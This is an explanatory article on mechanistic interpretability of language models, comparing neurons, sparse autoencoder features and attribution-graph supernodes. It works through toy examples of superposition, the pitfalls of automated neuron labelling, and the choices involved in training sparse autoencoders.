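# Neurons, sparse autoencoder features and attribution-graph supernodes as units of interpretation

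## What the three units are and where they come from

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by examining the numbers inside it. A language model produces too many of these numbers to explain at once, so researchers choose a smaller unit to explain and build larger explanations from many such units.

Three units are common in work on language models. A neuron is a part of the model. A sparse autoencoder feature is a part of a second network, which researchers train to re-express the model's internal activity in simpler pieces. A supernode is a group of entries in a diagram of the model's computation on particular prompts, and a person or a program chooses the group. Where a unit comes from affects how much one can learn about the model from an explanation of it. Papers give all three the same sort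 of short English description, which makes them easy to treat as interchangeable.

### One layer of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is a more likely continuation.

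Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the layers in terms of a residual stream. This is a running sum of vectors at each token position. It starts as the token's own vector, and every layer reads from it and adds to it:

stream after layer i = stream after layer i−1 + attention output + MLP output

The attention part of the layer has several heads, each of which takes information from the stream at some positions and writes it into the stream at another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down projection, to return it to the width of the stream.

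A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's hidden vector, taken after the nonlinear function and before the down projection. An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Many recent models use a gated MLP, where a neuron is still one coordinate of the vector that enters the down projection, but its value is the product of two separate projections of the residual stream, one of them passed through the nonlinear function.

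Whether a coordinate is likely to mean anything on its own depends on where it is in the model. If the residual stream were rotated and every matrix that touches it adjusted to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before, but each coordinate of the stream would hold a different mixture of the old ones. There is therefore little reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. The hidden vector of the MLP can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out like this a privileged basis, and typically reserve the word "neuron" for such coordinates. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask whether neurons are interpretable, but doesn't guarantee that they are.

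Some papers have nevertheless used the coordinates of the MLP output, after the down projection, as their "neurons". In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest sets of units that could reproduce a model's subject-verb agreement. The sets were about a hundred times smaller with true neurons, which come before the down projection, than with MLP output coordinates. Older comparisons in which neurons did badly may therefore have used output coordinates instead of true neurons.

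### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Neurons were the natural first choice, and in image models some of them have a clear function, such as detecting curves. Others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The activity of this neuron therefore reveals little about what the model is processing.

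The best-known explanation, the superposition hypothesis, holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, because an active concept also produces weak signals for several others. If each concept is rarely present, the interference is seldom serious, and the network benefits from representing more concepts.

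Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. Their toy model compresses a list of concept strengths x into a shorter vector h = Wx, and then tries to recover the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The smallest case can be worked by hand. Take two concepts and a single dimension, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0:

- If only the first concept is present, x = (1, 0) and h = 1. The output before ReLU is (1, −1), and ReLU turns it into (1, 0), which is correct.
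- If only the second is present, h = −1, and the output is (0, 1), also correct.
- If both are present, they cancel. Then h = 0 and the output is (0, 0), so the network loses both.

One dimension can thus hold two concepts if they rarely occur together. The networks learned this arrangement during training. When concepts were common, the networks stored only as many as they had dimensions and dropped the rest. As concepts became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones, first in opposed pairs like the one above and then in more elaborate arrangements. A version without the ReLU never stored more concepts than it had dimensions.

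That establishes superposition in toy networks trained on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about real networks, writing that it was "very unclear what to generalize". If there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one concept, so superposition implies polysemantic neurons. But finding polysemantic neurons in a real network does not establish superposition, because they can also arise without it in at least two ways.

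The simpler explanation is that concept directions may not line up with the neurons. Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons. The concepts don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes the general point that neurons stay polysemantic when concepts are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with the neurons.

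The other comes from the way language models learn. Bricken and colleagues tried to remove superposition by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once, and found that individual neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain this with the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two situations.

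The success of sparse autoencoders does not prove the superposition hypothesis either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that such methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition, and concludes that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that some of the observations behind the hypothesis may be due to the choice of text, since a unit that seems to mean one thing in one collection of documents may seem to mean something else in another.

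Researchers looked beyond neurons mainly because polysemanticity made them hard to interpret, though how hard has recently come into question. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons were polysemantic over their full range of activity, but about as easy to interpret as learned features when judged only by each neuron's strongest activations.

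### Where each unit comes from

A model's architecture fixes how many neurons it has and where they sit, and training determines what each one responds to. Interpretability researchers choose neither, and anyone who downloads the same model finds the same neuron at the same index in the same layer.

To obtain sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, researchers run a model on a large body of text, record the activations at one place in the model, and train a second network to reconstruct them using only a few of its hidden units at a time. Each hidden unit is an SAE feature, and the whole set is a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer with 512 neurons and used them to train dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. Researchers therefore choose the number of features, as well as the text and the place in the model. Bricken and colleagues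 took no position on whether a model is in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

The word "feature" is used in two senses. In the work on toy models it means a property of the input, whereas an SAE feature is a hidden unit in a particular trained network, which may or may not correspond to such a property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that many authors call the hidden unit a "latent" to avoid confusion.

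Supernodes come from attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of the units that contributed to a model's output on one prompt. Each node is a unit at a particular token position, and arrows show the units' effects on one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew such a graph for a model completing the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to that word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, and the three features had positive effects on the same later nodes, so the researchers merged them into one supernode. They might have had good reason to keep the features separate on a prompt about digital cameras.

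Ameisen and colleagues took the features inside that supernode from a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs instead of reconstructing an activation as an SAE does. Supernodes in published graphs usually group features from some kind of transcoder, so a finding about SAE features need not hold for them. People probably confuse the two kinds of feature because both networks produce a large dictionary of rarely active units, and both literatures call those units features.

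Supernodes can also be built from neurons, without a dictionary. Arora and colleagues traced how the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In a later paper, *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a clustering algorithm for the sorting, although they still chose the number of clusters.

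| Unit | What it is made of | Does it change if researchers retrain the dictionary? | Does it change with the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One coordinate of an MLP layer's hidden vector | No | No |
| SAE feature | One hidden unit of a second network, with the weights that activate it and the direction it contributes | Yes; a new run learns a new set, which may overlap with the old one | No |
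| Supernode | Several graph nodes, each a transcoder feature or a neuron at a token position | Yes if it groups learned features, no if it groups neurons | Yes; it belongs to the prompt or prompts studied |

The last column concerns the unit's identity. A neuron or feature remains the same unit from token to token, though its activation changes. A transcoder feature would get the same two answers as an SAE feature. Dictionaries can overlap unevenly. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when they trained transcoders again, features that closely matched a single neuron tended to reappear, while the others varied more.

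### Unit, label and claim

A sentence such as "the model has a Texas feature" combines a unit, a label and a claim, any of which can be wrong while the others are right. The unit is the object itself, identified by its index or, for a supernode, by a list of its members. The label is a description that a person or a language model attaches to the unit. The claim is a statement about what the model does, such as that it determines the state before it outputs the capital.

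Ameisen and colleagues report a mistake of this kind from their study of addition. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They first labelled it "the sum ends in 5", because that is what followed in the examples of text where it was active. Both labels fit those examples, but they differ on 32 + 43, where the sum ends in 5 but neither number ends in 6 or 9. The feature should be active on that problem if the first label is right and inactive if the corrected one is. Researchers can check all 10,000 two-digit addition problems to see exactly when a feature is active, but most subjects don't allow such a complete check. The same researchers say that their labels are typically much too coarse to account for a feature's exact activity.

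Correcting the label didn't change the feature, but it changed what one should claim about the model. A reader relying on the wrong label would conclude that the model already has the last digit of the answer at this point. The feature is actually an intermediate step that combines information about the two numbers and passes it to other features, which represent the sum.

An accurate label doesn't show how a neuron affects the model's answer. In the Dallas study, one neuron in the "say a capital" group had the automatically generated label 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals', which describes only the text on which the neuron is active. Arora and colleagues tested its effect by scaling its activation up and down on 50 questions about state capitals. In a majority of them, they could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Their "state" group also had sensible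 labels, but steering its six neurons left the top answer to the Dallas question unchanged. The labels may be good, but on that evidence it is hard to say what the group contributes to the answer.

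## Reading a single neuron

Researchers read a neuron by working out what activates it and how its activity affects the rest of the model. They run the model on a large text corpus and record the neuron's activation at every token. They look at examples from across its activation range, examine its output weights, then write a label and test it. Language models can now do the labelling cheaply, but many bad labels come from mistakes in the earlier steps.

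### Finding the right coordinate

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the open model from the Dallas study, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each. Its MLPs are gated, and Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, write the activation of one neuron as

a = SiLU(g · z) × (u · z)

Here z is the residual stream vector that the MLP reads, g and u are the neuron's two lists of input weights, and SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The down projection multiplies a by the neuron's output direction, which is one column of the down projection matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream. The value to record is a. Researchers who record the MLP output by mistake can tell from the length of the vector, which is 4,096 in this model instead of 14,336.

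The nonlinear function makes the hidden coordinates a privileged basis, meaning that the choice of axes affects what the network computes. Suppose an ordinary MLP with two neurons computes (1, −1) before ReLU. ReLU turns this into (1, 0). If we rotate the vector by 45 degrees first, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Training can therefore give a single neuron a specific role, such as staying at zero until certain inputs occur together. No later step applies such a function separately to each coordinate of the MLP output. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that this difference is why they found much smaller circuits with true neurons than with output coordinates.

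A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and large values of either sign matter. The choice of which sign is positive is arbitrary, because reversing both u and the output direction flips the sign of every activation of that neuron without changing the model's behavior. But strongly positive and strongly negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions, so researchers label the two signs separately. For example, the "say a capital" neuron from the Dallas study is L23/N8079−, meaning neuron 8079 of layer 23 when its activation is negative.

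The two halves sometimes have related meanings. Choi and colleagues show a neuron whose values are most negative on text about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and most positive on phrases such as "east coast". The connection is harder to see in other neurons. Arora and colleagues describe one that is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so a single label for both halves would be vague at best.

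### Looking at the whole range

Choi and colleagues wanted to see a wide range of behaviour, so they built their corpus from a large set of chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They cut it into sequences of up to 95 tokens. For each neuron, they kept the sequences with the most extreme positive activations and those with the most extreme negative activations.

These top examples are easy to collect and often suggest a label straight away, but they come from a small part of the neuron's range. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning when judged from their top examples alone. They therefore divided the range between zero and the maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. One author then scored neurons and features without knowing which were which, partly by checking whether the examples in each interval fitted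 the overall explanation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even form a hypothesis about it.

That result comes from a one-layer model with 512 neurons and an ordinary ReLU, so it's weak evidence about the neurons of a modern gated model. The sampling method applies to any model and takes little effort to adopt.

How often a neuron is active also matters. When Arora and colleagues traced circuits in Llama, they found that 12 neurons appeared for every dataset and at many token positions. They removed these by hand because the neurons were always active and seemed to carry nothing specific to the task. A list of top examples would not reveal this, since every neuron has some highest values and an explainer model will normally produce an explanation for them.

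### Reading the output weights

The examples show when a neuron is active, but two neurons can be active on the same text and do different things. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the case of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences.

To find a neuron's direct effect on the next token, researchers multiply its output direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. This gives one number, called a logit weight, for every token in the vocabulary. If a neuron has a logit weight of 2 for "Austin" and −1 for "Texas", an activation of 3 adds 6 to the logit for "Austin" and subtracts 3 from the logit for "Texas". An activation of −3 does the reverse, which is another reason to keep track of the sign.

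Only the differences between logit weights matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bricken and colleagues shifted the weights so that the median was zero, and looked for a separate cluster of tokens with weights well above the rest. They also list several ways logit weights can overstate a unit's effect. The weights may be too small to matter at the activations that occur. The unit may be active only where other parts of the model have already made those tokens very unlikely. The calculation also has to approximate the normalisation step before the logits.

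In a one-layer model, a neuron has no later layers to act through, so its logit weights cover nearly everything it does. That isn't true of a deep model. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues took 100 web documents and found, for each layer, the neuron that contributed most to the logit of the correct next token. In layer 0, this neuron was at an earlier token position than the prediction more than half the time. In those cases, its effect must have reached the prediction through attention, a path that logit weights leave out. Logit weights are therefore most useful for neurons in late layers. For an early neuron, they can look like noise even if the neuron does something important.

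### Writing a label and scoring it

People mostly wrote labels by hand until Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a language model to write them. An explainer takes pieces of text with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short description. A simulator is then given the description and some text without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means they don't track it at all.

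OpenAI used GPT-4 for both parts and labelled all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better labels than GPT-4. OpenAI also noted that the labels described a correlation and might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Choi and colleagues kept this design but changed most of its parts. The earlier explainer received a list of tokens with a number beside each. They found this format hard for a model to use, so they marked the highly activating tokens inside ordinary text instead. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to act as the simulator, so scoring took little enough compute that they could try many labels for each neuron and keep the best. They show five candidate labels for one neuron in the last layer. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation",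 which sounds plausible for almost any neuron, scored 0.01. The best label, a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

"Scaling Automatic Neuron Description" labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate labels for positive and negative activations, at a cost of about five US cents per neuron. On a subset that people also labelled, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. Each automatic label was the highest-scoring of 25 candidates, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

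The more recent *NeuronScope* (2026) can give a neuron several descriptions instead of a single label. It generates broad explanations from strongly activating text, breaks them into simpler parts, and groups the parts into separate meanings. It then revises each description according to how well it matches the neuron's activations. This suits polysemantic neurons, because a single description that covers all of a neuron's meanings tends to be vague.

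A label can score well and still be wrong. The research group EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, yet it can score well because the simulator correctly marks every time the feature is active. Neurons have the same problem, and its severity depends on the test text. If a neuron is fully active on 20 occurrences of "stop" in a 1,000-token text and zero elsewhere, including on 5 other occurrences of "stop", the broad label's predictions have a correlation of about 0.89 with the neuron's activations. In 10,000 tokens of more ordinary text, with the same 20 activations and 80 other occurrences of "stop", the correlation falls to about 0.45.

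Choi and colleagues' test text is more like the 1,000-token case. They scored each label on 20 strongly activating sequences, plus 5 random ones to penalise broad labels. The random sequences penalise a label like "technical terms", which would apply to a lot of random text, but they seem unlikely to penalise "the word stop", since five short sequences will rarely contain the word.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied stricter tests to the labels that Bills and colleagues had produced. One test checked whether a neuron was active on all text that referred to the concept in its label and on no other text. Another intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried the concept. Even the most confident labels had high error rates on the first test and showed little or no causal effect on the second. A label can fail the first test and still be a useful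 rough guide, but the lack of causal effect is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to explain the model's behaviour. Newer labels may do better, but they are still selected only by how well they predict activation.

### Two neurons and three concepts

A small example shows how a neuron can get a good score and a misleading label. Suppose three concepts produce the following activations in a layer with two neurons:

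| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron 2 responds to both B and C, and we can't tell from its value alone which one is present. C at full strength produces a value of 0.8, but so does B at a strength of 0.8. The value would distinguish them only if concepts always appeared at full strength, in which case 1 would mean B and 0.8 would mean C.

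Looking at both neurons helps distinguish B from C, since B at a strength of 0.8 gives (0, 0.8) and C gives (0.6, 0.8). But A at 0.6 together with B at 0.8 also gives (0.6, 0.8). The activations alone can't distinguish this combination from C, so to prefer C, one has to assume that the model usually represents few concepts at a time.

Suppose a researcher labels neuron 2 from its top examples. If all three concepts always appear at full strength, the top examples all contain B, and the label "B" looks excellent. Take a test text of 1,000 tokens, 20 with B, 20 with C and the rest with neither. A simulator that predicts 1 for B and 0 for everything else gets a correlation of about 0.78, although it misses half of the tokens that activate the neuron. If the test consists of top examples and a few random sequences that happen not to contain C, the correlation is 1.

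### Labels that depend on the corpus

The same neuron can get a different label if the corpus changes. In a corpus without B, the top examples of neuron 2 all contain C, and the researcher would label it "C" with the same confidence. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found units in BERT, an earlier language model, that seemed to encode one simple concept in the top sentences from one dataset and a different concept in the top sentences from another.

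Larger and more varied corpora make this less likely, so the Llama labelling project's mixture of chat and web text is an improvement on a single source. The problem remains, however, because any corpus contains some kinds of text much more often than others. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic made up only a small fraction of the examples, as expected, since only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script. If Arabic had been the only non-English language in the corpus, the neuron would probably have looked like an Arabic neuron.

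One way to check a neuron's label is to collect top examples separately from two or three very different corpora and label each set. If the labels disagree, the neuron either has several meanings or has a broader one that covers them all. If they agree, that is decent evidence for the label on those kinds of text, but not much evidence about kinds the corpora didn't include, such as source code.

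### Weak activations that do not fit

Even with the right corpus, a label based on a neuron's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones. In the toy example, C produces 80% of neuron 2's maximum value but never appears among its top examples. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons look much better on their strongest activations, which suggests that this problem is still common in newer models.

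Large activations tend to have larger effects than small ones. Bricken and colleagues could make a strong case for this in their one-layer model, where a unit's effect on the logits is nearly proportional to its activation. But Choi and colleagues report that neurons that contribute strongly to a behaviour can have activations outside the top range used to write their labels, and warn that the labels might not describe such cases. A researcher who looks up a neuron because it mattered on some prompt should therefore find where its activation on that prompt falls in the neuron's range, and read examples from the same part before relying on the label.

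Sometimes the label describes even the top examples poorly. One neuron in the subject-verb agreement study had an automatic label beginning "words indicating qualities or categories". When Arora and colleagues read the examples themselves, they found the neuron was active on plural nouns in several languages. The task was to choose between singular and plural verbs, so the automatic label missed the property that made the neuron relevant.

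### Context from further back

Researchers usually judge a neuron's top examples by the words around the token where the neuron is active. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues call this "locality bias" and measure how misleading it is in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked 128 neurons at random from each layer and ran the model on the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents. For each neuron, they took the 20 examples with the most positive activations and the 20 with the most negative.

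They then estimated how much each token had contributed to the activation. For a token with input vector x and a neuron with activation m, the contribution is

x · ∂m/∂x

The second factor measures how much the activation would change with a small change in the token's vector. Multiplying it by the vector estimates how much of the activation comes from that token.

The 8 preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. In later layers, they explained it less and less. This makes sense because each layer of attention can bring in more information from earlier positions, so by the middle of the model the vector at one token may contain a good deal about the whole text.

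The method treats attention patterns as fixed, so it measures the information a token supplies but not the token's influence on where the model attends. The researchers also excluded the special token at the start of every text, which received most of the attribution in later layers. They suspect this is linked to attention sinks, a known tendency of attention heads to put much of their attention on the first token. Because they cut each document at 128 tokens, the measurements don't cover long documents or conversations, where neurons may well depend on text even further back.

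A reader who sees only short excerpts may think a neuron is uninterpretable because its top examples have nothing obvious in common near the active token, when they share a topic or an instruction from several sentences earlier. The reader may also take a shared word as the whole explanation when the neuron is active on that word only in certain documents. Automated scoring has the same weakness. Bricken and colleagues tested labels on excerpts of nine tokens, which may have been enough for their one-layer model but would leave out much of what activates most neurons in Llama. Showing more of the text helps, and so does changing an earlier sentence to see whether the activation changes.

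### What a neuron can support

These problems don't affect the activation itself. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' activations, each multiplied by that neuron's output direction, plus a fixed bias in some models. Suppose the two toy neurons have output directions (2, 0) and (1, 3). When C is present, the output is 0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.8 × (1, 3) = (2, 2.4), of which neuron 2 contributes (0.8, 2.4). Anyone with the model and the text can check this calculation. It has no reconstruction error because it doesn't use a second network, and it remains correct even if the neuron's label is wrong.

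The much stronger statement "Neuron 2 represents B" is false in the toy example because the neuron also responds to C. "C is stored in neuron 2" is also false because part of C is in neuron 1. Setting neuron 2 to zero would change C's activations from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0), which could also be a weak A, so it would not simply remove C.

Real models can spread a concept across so many neurons that no single one reveals it. Bricken and colleagues searched the 512 neurons of their model for any with Arabic script among its top 20 examples. They found only one, with a single example in Arabic and 18 in English. Yet a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer had a feature that responded quite specifically to Arabic script. Someone reading the model neuron by neuron would almost certainly have missed that feature.

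## Training a sparse autoencoder and reading its features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can pick out a concept that is spread over many neurons, such as Arabic script, because each of its features is computed from every coordinate of an activation vector. Researchers have to make several choices when training an SAE, and these affect which features they find and how much of the activation the features account for.

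### Choosing the site and the text

An SAE learns from the activations at one place in the model, called its site. Bricken and colleagues used the hidden vector of an MLP, so each of their features is a combination of neurons. More recent public releases often use other sites. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs trained at three sites in every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team, 2026) uses the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen models.

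The site where a sparse autoencoder is trained limits what its features can show. The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a feature found there at layer 12 may represent information that layer 3 added. A feature found in an MLP's output represents something that MLP itself adds to the stream.

The choice of training text also matters, because an SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for something that rarely occurs in it. McDougall and colleagues used the same kind of text that Google used to train Gemma. For the chat versions of the models, they trained the SAEs further on real user prompts and the models' own replies. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on text from a single domain with the general-purpose SAEs from the first Gemma Scope release. The specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variation in the activations, so someone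 studying a narrow subject may do better to train a new SAE than to download one.

The researchers then run the model on the text and record one vector per token. Some vectors may be large enough to dominate training. The Qwen team removed these outliers, many of which came from the first token of a sequence. Their SAEs may therefore reconstruct such large vectors badly.

The usual measurements don't clearly show whether an SAE was trained on enough data. Bricken and colleagues thought their features became sharper with more data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. In one comparison, the share of the model's performance preserved when the SAE's output replaced the real activation rose only from 99.5% to 99.7%. An automated score for the features' labels rose from 0.65 to 0.69. These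 SAEs had more than a thousand features active at a time, far more than usual, which makes it easier to preserve the model's performance.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations and then tries to rebuild x from that list. The encoder computes the activation of feature i as

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's list of encoder weights and bᵢ is a number called its bias. The dot product eᵢ · x multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The function σ sets most of the activations to zero. The decoder then computes the reconstruction

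x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i and c is a fixed vector. The reconstruction error is x − x̂.

The number of features is the SAE's width, and it is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in x. With so many directions available, there are many ways to build the same vector, and training has to favour those that use few features. It does so by adjusting the weights to reduce

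loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

The first term is the squared length of the error, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Sparsity is usually reported as L0, the average number of features active on a token. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes accurate reconstruction and sparsity as competing objectives.

There are three common choices for σ:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero. The penalty is the sum of the activations, known as L1. Bricken and colleagues used this design.
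- JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature learns its own threshold, and the penalty is the number of active features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced this design, and Gemma Scope 2 uses it.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. L0 is then simply k, so no penalty is needed. Qwen-Scope uses this design.

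The L1 penalty makes feature activations too low. Suppose x is a times the unit-length direction of one feature, and no other feature is active. If the feature's activation is f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. If the penalty counts active features instead, an active feature adds λ to the loss however large its activation is, so the best active value is f = a. Leaving the feature off gives a loss of a², so activating it lowers the loss only if a² is greater than λ. Even a perfectly trained SAE would therefore leave out some weak concepts.

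### Three features for three concepts

In the earlier example with two neurons, concept A produced the activations (1, 0), B produced (0, 1) and C produced (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an SAE has three features with these vectors as decoder directions. Its encoder weights are five times the decoder directions, every bias is −4, c is zero, and σ is ReLU. When C is present, the encoder computes:

- Feature A: 5 × 0.6 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.
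- Feature B: 5 × 0.8 − 4 = 0.
- Feature C: 5 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8) − 4 = 1.

Only feature C is active, and the decoder returns 1 × (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly right. The same calculation for other inputs gives:

| Concepts present | Activation vector | Features A, B, C | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
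| C at half strength | (0.3, 0.4) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| A and C | (1.6, 0.8) | 4, 0, 4 | (6.4, 3.2) |

The SAE separates B from C, which neuron 2 couldn't do alone. But it can't distinguish C from the combination of A at 0.6 and B at 0.8. It activates its feature for C in both cases because its weights encode the assumption that few concepts are present.

The SAE fails in the last two rows. Half-strength C activates no features, because 5 × 0.5 − 4 is negative. When A and C occur together, the right features activate, but each has an activation of 4 instead of 1, so the reconstruction is four times too large.

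Both failures come from the overlap between the directions. The dot product of B and C is 0.8, so the bias has to cancel 0.8 times the encoder weight and still leave an activation of 1 when the right concept is present. The smallest weight that allows this is 5, with a bias of −4. With a weight that large, the activation rises steeply once it is above zero, so the overlap between A and C greatly increases the activation of both features.

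JumpReLU can do better because the threshold that determines whether a feature is active doesn't also reduce its activation. If the encoder weights equal the decoder directions and the threshold is 0.9, the SAE still reconstructs each single concept exactly. A and C together now give activations of 1.6 each, so the reconstruction is 1.6 times too large instead of four times too large. Half-strength C still doesn't activate any feature. Lowering the threshold below 0.5 would fix that, but feature C would then be active whenever A or B was present alone.

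TopK with the same encoder weights and k = 1 reconstructs half-strength C exactly, because C's value, though low, is the highest. But it can't represent A and C together. With k = 2 it can activate both, but then A on its own also activates feature C, at 0.6. A trained SAE with thousands of features can avoid some of these errors, but the same trade-off applies whenever directions overlap.

### Choosing the width and sparsity, and training

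McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to a million features and target L0 values from 10 to 150. For Qwen3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, the Qwen team used about 64,000 features and set k to 50 or 100. A wider SAE or a higher L0 generally improves reconstruction, but a higher L0 also leaves more features to explain on every token. Researchers have no agreed way to find the best combination. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory measure of quality and didn't find one, and McDougall and colleagues say there is still no consensus.

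During training, researchers usually keep every decoder direction at length 1. Without that rule, training an SAE with an L1 penalty could double the length of the decoder directions and halve the activations, which would lower the penalty without making the features sparser. McDougall and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096 vectors and raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 50,000 steps.

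Some features stop activating and are called dead. In the main SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied, 168 of the 4,096 features were dead, even though the researchers had periodically reset inactive features to match poorly reconstructed data. The Qwen team instead added a small term to the loss to discourage dead features, and reports that almost all of its SAEs ended with a negligible number of them.

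Features can also be active too often. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty for this and could eliminate every feature that was active on more than 10% of tokens. That probably makes the dictionary easier to read, but the absence of very common features then results from the training method, so it isn't evidence about the model.

### A detector and a direction

Each feature has an encoder, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. The two can differ in meaning. In the toy SAE they point the same way. McDougall and colleagues initialized their encoders as copies of their decoders, but then trained them separately.

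Suppose feature C in the toy SAE keeps its encoder but its decoder direction changes to (0, 1). The feature is still active on the same text, so a researcher who labels it from activating examples will still call it "C", even though it now adds B's direction to the reconstruction. Training would correct such a large mismatch because the reconstruction of C would be wrong. But the ordinary loss depends only on the activation at the SAE's own site, so it does not measure what later layers do with the direction.

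Most labels describe what a feature's encoder detects. A language model reads text on which the feature is active and writes a description, as for neurons. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these input-based labels with output-based ones, which researchers write by finding the tokens that the decoder direction makes more likely. The survey cites recent work in which output-based labels were more promising for controlling what a model writes. This makes sense because steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the model's activations and doesn't use the encoder.

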